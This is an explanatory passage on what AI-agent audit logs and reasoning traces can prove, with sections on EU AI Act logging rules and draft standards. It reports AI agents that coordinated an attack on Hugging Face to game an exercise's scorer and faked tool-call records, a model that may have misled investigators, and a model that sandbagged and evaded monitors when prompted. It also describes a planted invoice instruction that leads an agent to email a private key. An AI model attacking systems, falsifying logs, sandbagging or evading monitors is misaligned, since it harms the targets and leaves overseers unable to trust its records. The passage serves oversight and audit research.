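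A logged confirmation or grant doesn't show what the person understood. People tire of prompts, so asking for a separate approval each time may make careless approvals more likely. Zhao and colleagues point out that an auditor can also check a grant for a limited batch of actions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A log of clicks is not evidence that they understood the limitations or were aware of the bias.

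The finding on `tx-23` shows only that the email broke P-7, not whether the user wanted to send it. An audit should state such limits next to its verdict. For changes in public registries, *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes evidence records with separate fields for the claims each record supports and the claims it doesn't.

### What a key or an account identifies

A valid signature identifies a key, not the program or person that used it. Likewise, if the stranger logs in to one of the user's servers with the stolen SSH key, `id_ed25519`, the server's log will show a login with the user's key.

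An entry for an account identifies only the account. In state E, the gateway shows that the fourth email came from the agent's account, but there are at least three possible explanations:

- The agent sent it by a route that its log doesn't cover.
- The agent sent it by the usual route, and its log lost or omitted the entry.
- A person used the same account.

The same doubt arises on the errand if the agent sends mail through the user's browser. In a dispute, the user could blame the agent for an email they had written themselves, or the company that runs the agent could blame the user for one the agent sent. The mail service's log alone can't show whether the user or the agent sent the email.

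Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway record which client sent each email. Giving the agent its own login or token similarly helps identify its emails at the mail service, just as a separate operating-system account helps identify its actions on the laptop. This evidence is reliable only if nobody else can use the agent's credentials. If the malicious package copies the agent's token, emails sent by the package will look like the agent's.

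Even when a log reliably shows that the agent sent an email, several people may have contributed to that action. The user may have asked for it, a stranger may have planted the instruction, and the operator may have granted the agent overly broad permissions. Zhao and colleagues treat legal responsibility as a judgment separate from their verdicts.

### Reasoning text as evidence of motive

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a log may include this text. Suppose that just before emailing the private key, the model wrote, "The invoice says that whoever processes it must send this file." This is good evidence that the model had read the planted sentence, and it shows the user which document to examine. It doesn't prove that the sentence caused the email, because the model also generated this text, which may leave out whatever else influenced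 the tool call.

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, many of them impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 later joined the attack. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted.

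An obvious motive would have been to steal the answers. METR concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the exercise's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Three kinds of evidence pointed that way:

- **Reasoning and messages.** The agents discussed at length how to fool the scorer, and the attack grew out of that work.
- **What the agents already had.** They had worked out how to compute the secret "flag" that counts as a solution, and many were confident that their tasks were impossible. An answer key would have been of little use to them.
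- **Actions.** An agent that coordinated much of the work sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the exercise's targets. They found none, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack.

METR notes that the coordinator may simply have run out of budget, since its transcript ends soon afterward. The conclusion about motive is still fairly convincing because it doesn't depend on the reasoning alone.

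The agents' reasoning was also wrong about how the exercise worked. They believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have succeeded by submitting the flag they had computed. The reasoning text is still useful for explaining what they did.

In some transcripts, the agent's reasoning was more reliable than the record of its tool calls. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts. In one, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden command had run instead. The agent then wrote, in METR's paraphrase, that the fake had worked. The agents seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning, and METR isn't sure why. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged, and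 agents that expect somebody to read their reasoning might be less open.

The investigators also had to check whether their records were complete. They took 100 random messages from the agents' board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, although most transcripts were missing something.

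The investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it on purpose. The investigators also had no access to the unreleased model behind most of the attack, so they couldn't test whether it would still attack with no scorer to fool.

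Reasoning text may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests undetected and sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

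OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But Astra's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports lower scores on OpenAI's standard tests of how much the model's reasoning reveals about its misbehavior. An incriminating sentence in the log is still worth following up, but the absence of one is weaker evidence of good behavior for Astra than it was for GPT-5.6 Sol.

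### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after release, and helping the organizations that use it monitor its operation.

The Article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification (recognizing people at a distance, for example by their faces). Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

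*Article 12* doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or copies held by outsiders. It also doesn't require a record before each outside action, which Sharif's draft requires of high-risk systems. Zhao and colleagues point out that the Article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

The requirement applies from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring. It applies from August 2, 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which concerns regulated products. An agent that sorts one person's invoices would probably fall outside both groups, but the same agent could fall under Annex III if a company used it to screen job applications.

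*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight, which such logs don't capture. The confirmation for `tx-23` is an example. The wording of Article 12 doesn't clearly require additional records, though, so the paper's argument is about how to interpret it.

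### Standards that are still drafts

More detailed requirements should come from technical standards. None of the three most relevant documents was final in late September 2026:

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging of events in AI systems | Final draft, at the voting stage since August 28, 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the EU AI Act | Draft submitted for comments on May 28, 2026, with publication planned for May 2027 |
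| AIMS | Identity and permissions for agents | First IETF working-group draft, September 2026 |

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes common logging capabilities and a model for the information in a log. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) presents the ISO/IEC document and prEN 18229-1 as complementary, with both serving Article 12.

prEN 18229-1 is the subject of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European Committee for Standardization. If the EU's Official Journal cites the finished standard, products that follow it will benefit from a presumption that they meet the corresponding legal requirements. The draft defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". That is much broader than the absence of later changes, which is all a hash chain can help establish. A log that verifies but lacks the call for `id_ed25519` would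 fail this definition, so a buyer should ask what a vendor means by "integrity".

CEN also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a missing approval could be something to log. When harm from a system would be irreversible, the draft requires an organization to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, which could be too soon.

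AIMS began as a personal draft by several identity specialists, according to *Assembly Required*, an article from IDPro, an association for identity professionals. An IETF working group has since taken it up, which gives it more standing than the individual drafts by Sharif and Stone. It is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty. Zhao and colleagues report that the draft requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. These include the requested action but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the draft's minimum without showing whether the September bill went to the accountant or the stranger.
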